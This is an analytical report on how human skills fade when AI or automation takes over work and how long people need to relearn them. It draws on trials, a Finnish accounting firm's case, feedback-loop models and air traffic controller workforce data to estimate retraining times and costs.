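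More often, researchers test how doctors perform while AI is on. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which readers typically caught 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that nothing was there. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less at the cancers. This degree of trust in AI is a serious problem, but the experiment doesn't show what readers could do without it.

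*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports "demonstrable deskilling" among hospital staff who plan radiation treatment with AI. It bases this on an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of planners worked without the software. The exercise is weak evidence that their skills faded, because there are no scores from before the AI was introduced.

### Two trials that measure something else

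Two randomized trials from 2026 often come up in discussions of AI and lost skills, but neither measures the decay of an established skill. Both compared people who had AI help to people who didn't, so they provide stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python at least weekly. They had up to 35 minutes to write code with Trio, a Python library none of them knew, and half of them had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI right afterward, the assisted group averaged 50% and the other group 67% (d = 0.74). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assisted group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

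Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers worked, describes the assisted group's score as 17% lower, but the gap was 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the other group's score. Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant.

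The engineers had never learned Trio, so they could not have forgotten it. The trial measures skill formation, and Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, call the failure to form a skill "never-skilling". New staff who have only ever worked with AI would need original training, with no earlier learning to shorten it.

AI hinders learning in some cases but not others. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high school students in which access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later unassisted exam by 17%. It also describes a trial in which 968 people practiced empathic communication with AI feedback and improved by nearly a standard deviation. The results may differ because people in the second trial still did the task themselves.

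The other trial tested something closer to an existing skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on fractions and reading comprehension with 1,222 adults. Some had an AI assistant that could give them the answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three additional problems.

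| Last three problems | Solved: AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but those with AI could solve three without knowing any arithmetic. This removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with an unassisted test beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

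In all three experiments, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in correct answers, though the skipping difference in the second experiment could be due to chance. Some of the gap in correct answers may therefore come from people who didn't try. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so they had little reason to try. The group without AI had also just done more unassisted practice, which could explain some of the remaining gap. Most adults learned fractions years earlier and could not have lost the skill in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

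## Accountants who had to take back a task after years of automation

The people in those trials lost their AI assistant after minutes, but a Finnish accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees had used software for years to handle its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of long-lived property such as buildings and machines. When the firm dropped the software in 2015, its accountants struggled to do the work themselves again.

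*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) extended it with more interviews. Penttinen told Athow (2025), in an interview for TechRadar Pro, that the researchers found the case by chance when someone at the firm mentioned the problem in passing. He added that organizations rarely let researchers study their failures, so one known case is little evidence of how common such problems are.

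The two papers differ on how long the firm used the software. The 2018 paper gives more than a decade, starting around 2005, while the 2023 paper gives seven years, starting in 2008. The later date is more likely because the team leader had just joined the firm when he managed the software's introduction, and the researchers list him as having worked there for nine years when they interviewed him in 2016 and 2017. So the accountants had probably gone about seven years without doing the task by hand.

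### Two sets of figures for one machine

A company that buys a machine usually spreads the cost over several years, which accountants call depreciation. Finnish companies often have to calculate depreciation in two ways. According to Microsoft's notes for users of its accounting software, they commonly record an equal amount each year in their books, separately calculate a percentage of the remaining value, and have to enter the difference. The Finnish Tax Administration's *Purchase prices of assets, deducted fully or through depreciation* gives the normal tax limit for machinery as 25% of the remaining value per year.

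Suppose a company pays €10,000 for a machine and plans to write it off over five years:

| Year | Depreciation in the books | Maximum tax deduction | Tax minus books | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2,000 | €2,500 | +€500 | +€500 |
| 2 | €2,000 | €1,875 | −€125 | +€375 |
| 3 | €2,000 | €1,406 | −€594 | −€219 |
| 4 | €2,000 | €1,055 | −€945 | −€1,164 |
| 5 | €2,000 | €791 | −€1,209 | −€2,373 |

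In the first year, the company can deduct €500 more than its plan allows for, but only if an accountant enters the extra amount in the books as a "depreciation difference". In the third year the running total turns negative, because the company has written off more in its books than the tax rules allow. The company puts the excess €219 "on the shelf", reports it on a separate form and deducts it in a later year. After five years the machine is worth nothing in the books, but the company still has €2,373 of the machine's cost left to deduct.

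Calculating depreciation for one machine is manageable, but the tax rules pool all of a company's machinery into a single balance, so after a few years of purchases and sales it is hard to trace a mismatch back to its source. Buildings have different depreciation rates, and the main tax form, the Finnish Tax Administration's *Itemization of Reserves, Revaluations, and Depreciation of Fixed Assets 2026* (2026), has separate sections for six classes of assets. The accounting firm's clients included energy companies, which own a lot of equipment.

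An accountant entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the software calculated both sets of figures, recorded the difference and produced a report laid out like the tax form. It also suggested answers to questions the tax agency was likely to ask. Rinta-Kahila (2024) points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the software used fixed rules and no machine learning.

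### The entries nobody knew about

Managers dropped the software because they wanted one accounting system for the whole firm. When the accountants could request features for the new system, they could not list everything the old one had done. One of them, whom the researchers call Amy, said they had not even known about some of its steps. The project left out what people had called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that recorded the depreciation differences.

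The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants worked in Excel and missed some entries. Reports differ on how long this lasted. In 2018 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported that problems appeared after several months and that two years of entries were missing. An accountant they call Sue remembered noticing after a year. According to their 2023 paper, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatched balance sheets some months after the switch. These reports may be compatible, since two missed year-end entries can be only 12 months apart.

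One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures at all. The firm had to hire consultants from the company that had sold it the old software. The consultants reconstructed the differences and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

Ordinary tests of skill decay would miss part of this problem because the examiner specifies the task, such as which maneuvers a returning pilot must fly. Nobody gave the accountants a list of what the software had been doing, so they had to find out that a step existed before they could relearn it.

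The case is weaker evidence about how much any one person forgot. Sue had been at the firm for about 15 years and knew the manual method before the software arrived, so she is a lapsed expert, but Amy had never done the task by hand. The 2023 paper counts four people with first-hand experience of "skill erosion", but its definition includes skills that people failed to develop. Of the four, only Sue and the team leader, John, clearly knew the work well before the software arrived.

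Even Sue's difficulties were only partly due to forgetting. Finnish rules on fixed assets change often, and the software had updated itself each time, so she had new rules to learn as well as old ones to recall. The researchers could not separate the effects of forgetting from those of the rule changes, because nobody had tested the accountants before, during or after the years of automation.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, and the 2018 paper relied mainly on the three who had worked with both systems. The accountants disliked the manual work and wanted the automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the change had been. But they were legally responsible for the tax reports and had little to gain from admitting that they did not understand them. Outsiders also noticed the errors. It is fairly clear that the team could not do the job in 2015, but it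 is unclear how much of that was due to skill decay.

### Relearning from old forms and records

The accountants could still open the software's records for longstanding clients, so they began by copying its finished tax reports into Excel and trying to work out how it had reached each number. They then compared their own calculations with the old results. This solved some of the simpler cases because the software had followed fixed rules and had rarely made mistakes.

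The accountants also studied tax regulations and the software's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. As they worked out each type of case, they wrote instructions for the next person. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. It bought help from the former vendor for the hardest cases. Because the team used all these methods at around the same time, it is unclear which helped most.

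Nobody measured how long relearning took. The interviewers planned to ask whether people had returned to their old level, but the only published finding on this is that skills were on a "clear upward trend" by mid-2017. That was roughly two years after the switch, and perhaps only a year after the team understood what was wrong.

Those are calendar years, and the accountants had other work, so they may have practiced for only a modest number of hours. The Army's combat engineers had 27 hours of retraining in their trade scheduled over three days. At one hour a week, the same course would have taken half a year.

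The only information on workload concerns Sue. She had mostly done basic accounting, with some fixed-asset work, but after the switch fixed assets took up most of her time. Much of the increase came from doing the job by hand, which would take longer even after she had relearned it. For example, if fixed assets had taken her half a day a week with the software, three days a week in the first year without it, and two days a week after that, relearning would have taken one day a week for a year, or about 46 working days. Working without the software would have added another day and a half every week, even after the first year.

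The researchers do not report the consultants' fees, the cost of the courses or any lost business. John told them that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was "the way to go". He also valued the knowledge his team had regained, because people who understand the calculation can tell when a number looks wrong. According to Rinta-Kahila, the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency left his team unprepared.

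The firm later tried to automate the more repetitive steps again, while expecting the accountants to keep up their knowledge. It also stopped relying on the team leader to settle every question, so that more people would have to know the answers.

### How reliance and skill loss reinforce each other

While they used the software, the accountants had little reason to maintain their skills. Amy often tuned out during internal training because the software already contained the new rules. Another accountant, Mary, pasted its suggested answers into her replies to the tax agency without thinking much about them. The program could show how it had calculated a figure, but people rarely used that function. The firm required only one accountant to attend outside training, and that person left soon after the decision to drop the software.

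Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this with a diagram of feedback loops. People can make a burdensome task easier slowly, by practicing it, or immediately, by giving it to software. If the software works well, they stop following what it does, checking its results, and keeping up with the rules. Their skills fade, which makes the task look even harder and the software even more attractive.

In a second loop, automation frees up time and improves results, so managers see no reason to insist on training, and skills fade further. Neither loop produces a visible warning while the software keeps working. Penttinen told Athow that the system was, in a way, "too perfect".

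The interviews support most of these links, but support is weaker for the one from lost skill back to greater reliance. The software had done nearly all the work from the start, so reliance had little room to grow. The accountants pleaded for automation after the switch, as the loop predicts, but they might have done so anyway because the manual work was tedious. The researchers showed the diagram to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing. Their response suggests that the problem is familiar in the profession, but it does not test the theory.

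Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, express a similar loop as a pair of equations. Let s be a person's skill and a the AI's skill, both from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of tasks the person gives to the AI:

- change in skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − D × p × s]
- change in reliance = k × p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

People gain skill by doing tasks themselves and lose it when they hand tasks over to the AI, with D setting how strongly disuse reduces skill. They rely on the AI more whenever it outperforms them, and k sets how quickly their habits change.

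With the paper's default settings of a = 0.5 (the AI's skill) and D = 2, someone who always delegates a third of the tasks ends up with a skill of 0.5, equal to the AI's. But if that person can adjust how much to delegate, the balance is unstable. Slightly more reliance eventually leads to no skill and full delegation, and slightly less leads to full skill and no delegation. Better AI makes full delegation more likely. If a = 0.95, a person as skilled as the AI tips toward full delegation after delegating only about 3% of the tasks. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to real workers, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and do not predict what would happen in an office. The model also leaves out any requirement to keep practicing, which an employer could use to interrupt the cycle of delegation and skill loss.

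Park, Kim and Han (2026) use a similar model in *The enrichment paradox* but are more pessimistic about recovery. They argue that once skill has fallen far enough, even removing the AI completely will not bring it back on any practical timescale. The accountants' progress is evidence against this, although they had kept their general accounting knowledge and so had not lost all their skill. The model also rests on little evidence, because Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in each of four professions or activities from a single result. One of these results was the fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists, which AI may not have caused.

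The claim also does not follow from Park and colleagues' own equation. When a person does all the work again, skill h grows at a rate proportional to (h + 0.01)(1 − h). At that rate, a person starting from zero needs only about three times as long to reach 90% of full skill as a person starting from 50%. The 0.01 represents how much someone with no skill left can still gain from education or training, and Park and colleagues assumed its value. If it were 0.1, starting from zero would take only about twice as long. The accountants had courses, consultants and years of correct examples to learn from, so even Amy, who had never done the task by hand, did not have to work it out alone.

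## Estimating how long people would need to take back a function from AI

Nobody has measured how long a whole profession would need to take back a job that AI had done for ten years. The closest case is the accounting firm, but that was one small team. An estimate has to combine how many former experts are still available, how fast they relearn and how long beginners take to train, then allow for a shortage of teachers and changes in the field.

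This example assumes that AI completely takes over the work of a profession of 1,000 experts on a single day. From then on, nobody does the work by hand and no newcomers learn it. Beginners used to need four years of full-time training. These assumptions keep the arithmetic simple.

### Who is left after ten or twenty years

If the same share of experts leaves every year, then

experts left = starting number × (1 − yearly exit rate)^years

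With 5% leaving each year, 599 of the 1,000 remain after 10 years and 358 after 20. The number drops below 800 after 4.4 years and below 500 after 13.5.

In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the FAA forecasts that it will lose 760 of its 10,693 fully certified controllers in fiscal year 2026, or 7.1%. Half of these losses are promotions and transfers, and the agency could presumably call many of those people back in an emergency. Retirements, resignations, dismissals and deaths make up the other half, or 3.6% of certified controllers. After ten years, about 480 of every 1,000 controllers would remain at the 7.1% rate, and about 700 at the 3.6% rate.

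Doctors leave at similar or lower rates. UCSF's *New Research Reveals Rising Physician Attrition Puts Healthcare Workforce at Risk* describes a study of more than 712,000 US physicians in which the share leaving clinical practice each year rose from 3.5% in 2013 to 4.9% in 2019. *Trends in Physician Exit From Fee-for-Service Medicare* gives 1.8% for 2010 and 3.6% for 2023. Both studies used bills to Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing rates of physician attrition across the United States*, the first study counted doctors as having left if they billed for too few visits three years in a row, which would include someone who had moved into hospital management and could still return.

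A constant departure rate probably overstates how many experts remain after a long gap, because published rates describe workforces that keep taking in young people, while a closed group of lapsed experts only gets older. Suppose everyone in a profession works as an expert for exactly 20 years and then retires. In normal times 5% would leave each year, as in the example, but ten years after the last newcomer qualified only 500 of the 1,000 would be left, and after 20 years none would. Controllers usually have to retire at 56, so after 20 years only those who were under 36 at the start could still work.

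### When half the workforce is back, and when 80% is

The time each lapsed expert needs follows from the definition of savings:

relearning time = original training time × (1 − savings)

If the original training took four years, savings of 90% would leave about 5 months of relearning, 80% about 10 months, and 50% two years. The helicopter pilots, who needed 16.2 hours of flying after nine years away, had savings of 81% to 91%. Hammerton's joystick users had only 50% after six months. Nobody has measured savings for a job that takes four years to learn, so anything from about 5 months to two years is plausible.

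Replacements need the full four years. For now, the table assumes that there are enough teachers, every remaining expert agrees to return, beginners start on the first day, and 5% of experts still leave each year during retraining.

| Years AI did the job | Experts left | Target | 90% savings | 80% savings | 50% savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 857 | 500 | 5 months | 10 months | 2 years |
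| 3 | 857 | 800 | 5 months | 10 months | 4 years |
| 10 | 599 | 500 | 5 months | 10 months | 2 years |
| 10 | 599 | 800 | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 20 | 358 | 500 | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 20 | 358 | 800 | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |

After three years, how much people have forgotten affects both the date when half the workforce is restored and the date when the 80% target is met. After ten years, it affects only the first. Raising savings from 50% to 90% would restore half the workforce 19 months sooner but would not bring the 80% target forward, because too few experts remain to reach it. After 20 years, turnover determines both dates. Even if the remaining 358 experts had forgotten nothing, the profession would still wait four years for beginners to fill the shortfall.

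Some experts leave each year, so lapsed experts can restore a target share of the original workforce without new recruits only if the years of automation plus the relearning time stay below a limit. At 5% annual turnover, the limit is 13.5 years for half the workforce and 4.4 years for 80% of it. At the FAA's turnover rate of 7.1%, the limits fall to 9.4 and 3.0 years.

The estimate of ten months to restore half the workforce after ten years depends heavily on how many former experts return and pass. About 575 experts remain by the time the relearning ends, so 87% of them must do so to reach the 500 needed. If only 80% did, there would be 460, and reaching half the workforce would take four years. In comparison, 75% of the recalled combat engineers who had served a full tour were proficient after their five-day course, even though they had volunteered.

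Hiring rules can also cancel the advantage of having learned a job before. The FAA's route for experienced air traffic controllers requires 52 consecutive weeks of certified work within the past five years. If a profession kept a rule like that after ten years of automation, all its former experts would count as beginners, however quickly they could relearn. Preparing a beginner may also take longer than the training itself. *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that new controllers need two to six years from application to full certification. Some applicants wait two years for medical clearance alone.

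### What has changed in the meantime

Savings apply only to knowledge that is still current. If a share of the field has been replaced by new material, and experts learn the new part no faster than beginners do, then

relearning time = original training time × (1 − savings × share of the field unchanged)

Suppose 2% of what an expert needs to know changes each year. After ten years, 82% is unchanged, so the savings in training time fall from 80% to 65%, and relearning takes 17 months instead of 10. After 20 years, it takes 22 months. If 5% changes each year, as it might in tax law, relearning after ten years takes 25 months.

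These rates of change are guesses. An experienced accountant probably learns a new tax rule faster than a novice does, which would shorten the times. But if the AI has changed how the work is done, there may be nobody who can teach the current method, and people would first have to work it out from the system's records, as the Finnish accountants did.

### Too few places and too few teachers

The FAA says training capacity is the main limit on how fast its workforce can grow. GAO reports that the main shortages are of instructors and simulators. Working controllers have to oversee some of the training at the FAA's academy, and short-staffed facilities may be reluctant to release them.

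The profession in the example normally loses 50 experts a year. Training takes four years, so it needs 200 training places to replace them. The next table shows what happens if it has 200 places, or more, when it takes the job back after ten years, assuming savings of 80% and an unchanged field. Lapsed experts get the first places because they need them for the shortest time, and beginners fill the rest.

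| Training places | Half the workforce back | 80% back |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.4 years | 18 years |
| 400 | 1.6 years | 5.6 years |
| 600 | 10 months | 4.8 years |
| No limit | 10 months | 4 years |

With 200 training places, the profession produces about 50 new experts a year but loses 30 to 40 as its numbers recover, so it hardly grows. Doubling the places shortens the time needed to recover to 80% by more than 12 years. A profession that had closed its training schools while AI did the work would start with fewer than 200 places.

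Dropouts slow the process further. GAO found that 43% of people who started at the FAA's academy after applying without experience between 2017 and 2022 were no longer controllers or trainees by 2024. At that rate, 400 beginners would yield about 230 experts, although people who leave early free their places for others.

The closest real case is the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) reports that the government fired more than 11,000 controllers after the strike. The FAA had employed 16,200, so it kept roughly a third. In September 1990 it had 10,800 fully qualified controllers, still about 2,400 fewer than before the strike, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991). After nine years, the FAA had rebuilt its fully qualified workforce to only 82% of its earlier size, although the job now takes two to three years to learn.

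A lack of qualified instruction contributed to this shortfall. GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) reported that some facilities that year could not provide both adequate coverage and qualified instruction. Forgetting played no part, since the controllers who remained were in practice. Part of the shortfall was deliberate. GAO told Congress that the FAA had thought its old total of 16,200 positions was more than it needed and planned to rebuild with several thousand fewer. But most facilities were also below the FAA's own goal of having 75% of their controllers fully qualified.

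After ten years of complete automation, the problem would be worse than in 1981 because no practising experts would be left to teach. The first group would have to relearn from manuals, old records and each other. Suppose 20 people do this in ten months and each then teaches four others at a time. There would be 100 experts after about 19 months and 500 after 29, compared with ten months if teachers had been available from the start.

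### A checklist, a steering task and a diagnosis

Few functions that people might take back from AI need four years of training, so the same calculation is worth repeating for three different kinds of task: a long procedure with a written checklist, a perceptual-motor task such as steering a vehicle by remote control, and a diagnostic task such as finding the cause of faults in a power network.

No study provides training hours and savings for tasks like these after ten years of disuse, so every input below is an assumption. The range for steering is based on the results for helicopter pilots. The range for the checklist is wide because people forget arbitrary steps quickly but can recover them from a written list. The range for diagnosis is lower because airline pilots who relied on automation did much worse at working out problems than at handling the aircraft.

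| Assumption | Checklist | Steering | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 40 hours | 200 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Savings after ten years | 50% to 90% | 80% to 90% | 50% to 80% |
| Trainees per instructor | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Training per week | 40 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours |

These assumptions give the following estimates if 599 of 1,000 experts are left and there are enough instructors. The costs cover 800 people: all 599 experts, who would be retrained, and 201 beginners. They leave out anyone who quits before finishing.

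| Result | Checklist | Steering | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the workforce back | half a day to 3 days | 2 to 4 weeks | 20 to 50 weeks |
| 80% back | 1 week | 20 weeks | 100 weeks |
| Trainee hours | 10,000 to 20,000 | 52,000 to 64,000 | 1.3 to 2.0 million |
| Instructor hours | 1,300 to 2,500 | 52,000 to 64,000 | 320,000 to 500,000 |

Beginners make up a quarter of the 800 but take up most of the training hours for steering and 40% to 63% of those for diagnosis. Hardly any of this matters for the checklist, because an organization that can find the list and the equipment could have people working within days, even if its experts had forgotten nearly everything.

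The number of instructors is likely to be the tightest limit on retraining for diagnosis. If an instructor teaches 1,600 hours a year, retraining needs 200 to 310 instructor-years, and the only possible instructors are among the 599 people who need retraining themselves. Steering needs far fewer training hours in total, but each hour requires an instructor and probably a simulator. With 50 simulators in use for 40 hours a week, training for steering would take 26 to 32 weeks instead of 20.

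### How large a reserve has to be

These estimates assume that an organization can wait. Gan and Gan consider staff who take over checking work for errors when an automated checker fails, and who must meet a certain standard from the first day. They ask how much human capability must be in place at the start so that enough is left when new training takes effect.

Suppose the organization needs a capability of 1, loses 10% of what it has each period, and starts training people when the checker fails. The training first counts four periods later. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three, so it falls short almost immediately. To have 1 left after three periods, it must start with

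1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

The exponent is three, although training takes four periods, because the first decision comes before any loss. The old staff must cover periods 0 through 3, and the newly trained staff arrive in period 4. Counting four losses would give 1.524, which is more than the organization needs.

Training already under way reduces the reserve an organization needs. If trainees worth 0.2 are due to qualify one period after the failure, the organization can start with 1.150. That rises to 1.235 when they qualify, then falls to 1.111 and 1 over the next two periods. The reserve can also be smaller if the failure ends sooner, outside help comes, or checking by hand keeps people's skills up.

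The estimate should also count experts who leave. If 5% leave each year, the example profession would need 500 / 0.95³, or 583, at the start to keep 500 at work through the four years it takes to train beginners. If those who stayed also lost 10% of their skill each year, it would need the equivalent of 800. The figure of 583 is probably closer, since people who do the work every day should not be losing the skill.

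Gan and Gan also propose ways to measure these quantities. An organization would regularly test its staff without the automated checker, on new cases whose correct answers independent experts had settled. Where real errors are rare, it could plant some. Testers would record false alarms as well as missed errors, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. The two rates combine into a sensitivity score:

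d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good work wrongly rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who catches half the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good work scores 0 + 1.645, or about 1.6. Someone who catches 90% of the errors with the same rate of false alarms scores about 2.9.

The organization could estimate how much capability survives each period by repeating the test and recording how much each person practiced in between. Training records would show how long newcomers take to become competent. But the tests have to be large. In Gan and Gan's example, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 with 100 faulty cases and 100 good ones, which is too large to detect one period's decline. They suggest using more cases, testing at longer intervals or pooling results across people.

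Test scores alone do not measure how long relearning takes, so an organization planning a return to manual work would also have to retrain some of the people it tested and record how many hours each needed to pass.

### Forgetting rates that do not measure disuse

Park and colleagues have published fitted forgetting rates, from 0.002 to 0.047, that might seem to supply the missing figures. They calculated each one from a single reported decline:

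rate = −ln(1 − decline) / time

| People | Decline | Time | Rate | What the decline is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | Lower exam scores than students without AI |
| Endoscopists | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | Lower detection after AI arrived |
| GPS users | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | An estimate based on a correlation |
| Airline pilots | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | Share of pilots who failed simulator tasks |

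The rates have different units, so they do not form a single range. The endoscopists' rate comes to about 0.085 a month, over 40 times the pilots' rate. Converting the students' rate would require knowing how far apart the sessions were.

More importantly, none of the four groups had stopped doing something they once did well. The students were still learning the material, so the difference may be skill they never acquired. The endoscopists kept doing colonoscopies without AI throughout. Park and colleagues described a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory as consistent with a loss of about 30%, but a correlation can't show how much anyone lost.

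Park and colleagues count the pilots' 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill, reasoning that nearly all the pilots had once been able to do the tasks. But failures can rise much faster than average skill falls, as they did in the resuscitation tests. The pilots were also still flying, and the 240 months represent a whole career with an autopilot.

Planners using these rates would estimate that after ten years, people keep 79% of their skill at the pilots' rate but less than 0.01% at the endoscopists' rate. Neither study measured how well skills survive without use, so the gap between these estimates is not a measured difference in how long the two skills last.

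The model gives no usable recovery time either. According to its supplement, going from no skill to half skill takes about 2,000 time units, but the model's equation gives about 92. A time unit also has no fixed length.

### Regular practice or retraining later

An organization could avoid much of the retraining by keeping its experts in practice while AI does the job. Whether that costs less depends on how many hours of practice they need. Over ten years, with 5% leaving each year, the 1,000 experts would spend a total of about 8,000 person-years in practice. Only 599 of them would still be there to benefit at the end. Practice therefore costs fewer hours than retraining only if

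yearly practice per person < (599 / 8,025) × relearning time

or about 7.5% of the relearning time.

| | Relearning time | Break-even practice per year |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 4 to 20 hours | 20 minutes to 1.5 hours |
| Steering | 20 to 40 hours | 1.5 to 3 hours |
| Diagnosis | 800 to 2,000 hours | 60 to 150 hours |

Three hours of practice a year is unlikely to keep anyone up to standard at steering. Even airline pilots with four simulator sessions a year sometimes exceeded the licensing limits. Letting the skill lapse and retraining people when needed would usually be cheaper, as the Army's figures also suggest. The case for practice is stronger for diagnosis, because 60 to 150 hours a year is one to three hours a week, though nobody knows whether that is enough. The quarterly minimum for reactor operators adds up to at least 224 hours a year, which is more than the break-even amount,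 but they can't take months to retrain when their skills are needed.

The break-even figures apply if the organization is certain to need its experts after ten years. If the chance is only one in five, the figures fall to a fifth, or 12 to 30 hours a year for diagnosis. Longer gaps also favor retraining over continued practice, because more of the practice goes to people who will have left before they are needed. For a 20-year gap, the break-even is under 3% of the relearning time.

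The work lost while people retrain can outweigh all this. If an organization chooses to take a job back, the AI can keep doing it during the retraining, so little work is lost. If the AI suddenly becomes unavailable, the work stops. For the diagnostic task, going without the work of 1,000 people for 20 to 50 weeks would mean losing 800,000 to 2 million hours, about as many as the retraining itself would take.

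Another option is to keep a small group of experts in practice who could do the most urgent work and teach the rest. If 100 experts practiced diagnosis for 100 hours a year, and new people replaced those who left, this would take about 100,000 hours over ten years, an eighth of the time needed to keep everyone in practice. If people then had to take diagnosis back from AI, each expert could teach four colleagues, so 500 people would be ready after 20 to 50 weeks. Starting with 20 people who had to teach themselves would take three rounds of training, or 60 to 150 weeks. But the 100 experts would have little time for diagnosis while they taught.

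The US Navy faced a similar choice about submarine designers in the 2000s, when it expected to go several years with no new submarine to design. RAND's *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* compared keeping more designers than the work required with letting the workforce shrink and rebuilding it later. John Schank, who led the study, said rebuilding would cost more than keeping some designers at work, according to DefenceTalk's *Navy Should Start Next Nuclear Submarine Design*. In *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities*, RAND recommended that the Navy consider starting the next design early and spreading it over more years, or paying for more designers than it needed. Many designers would have lost their jobs without work, so the study concerns turnover at least as much as forgetting.

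Organizations can also spend money to keep people from leaving. In 2025 the FAA paid about $12.3 million, or roughly $31,000 each, to keep almost 400 controllers and supervisors who could have retired. Some would have stayed anyway, so each retirement it delayed cost more than that. In the example profession, cutting the exit rate from 5% to 3% would leave 737 experts after ten years instead of 599. Without that cut, the profession would need to train 138 replacements for four years each.
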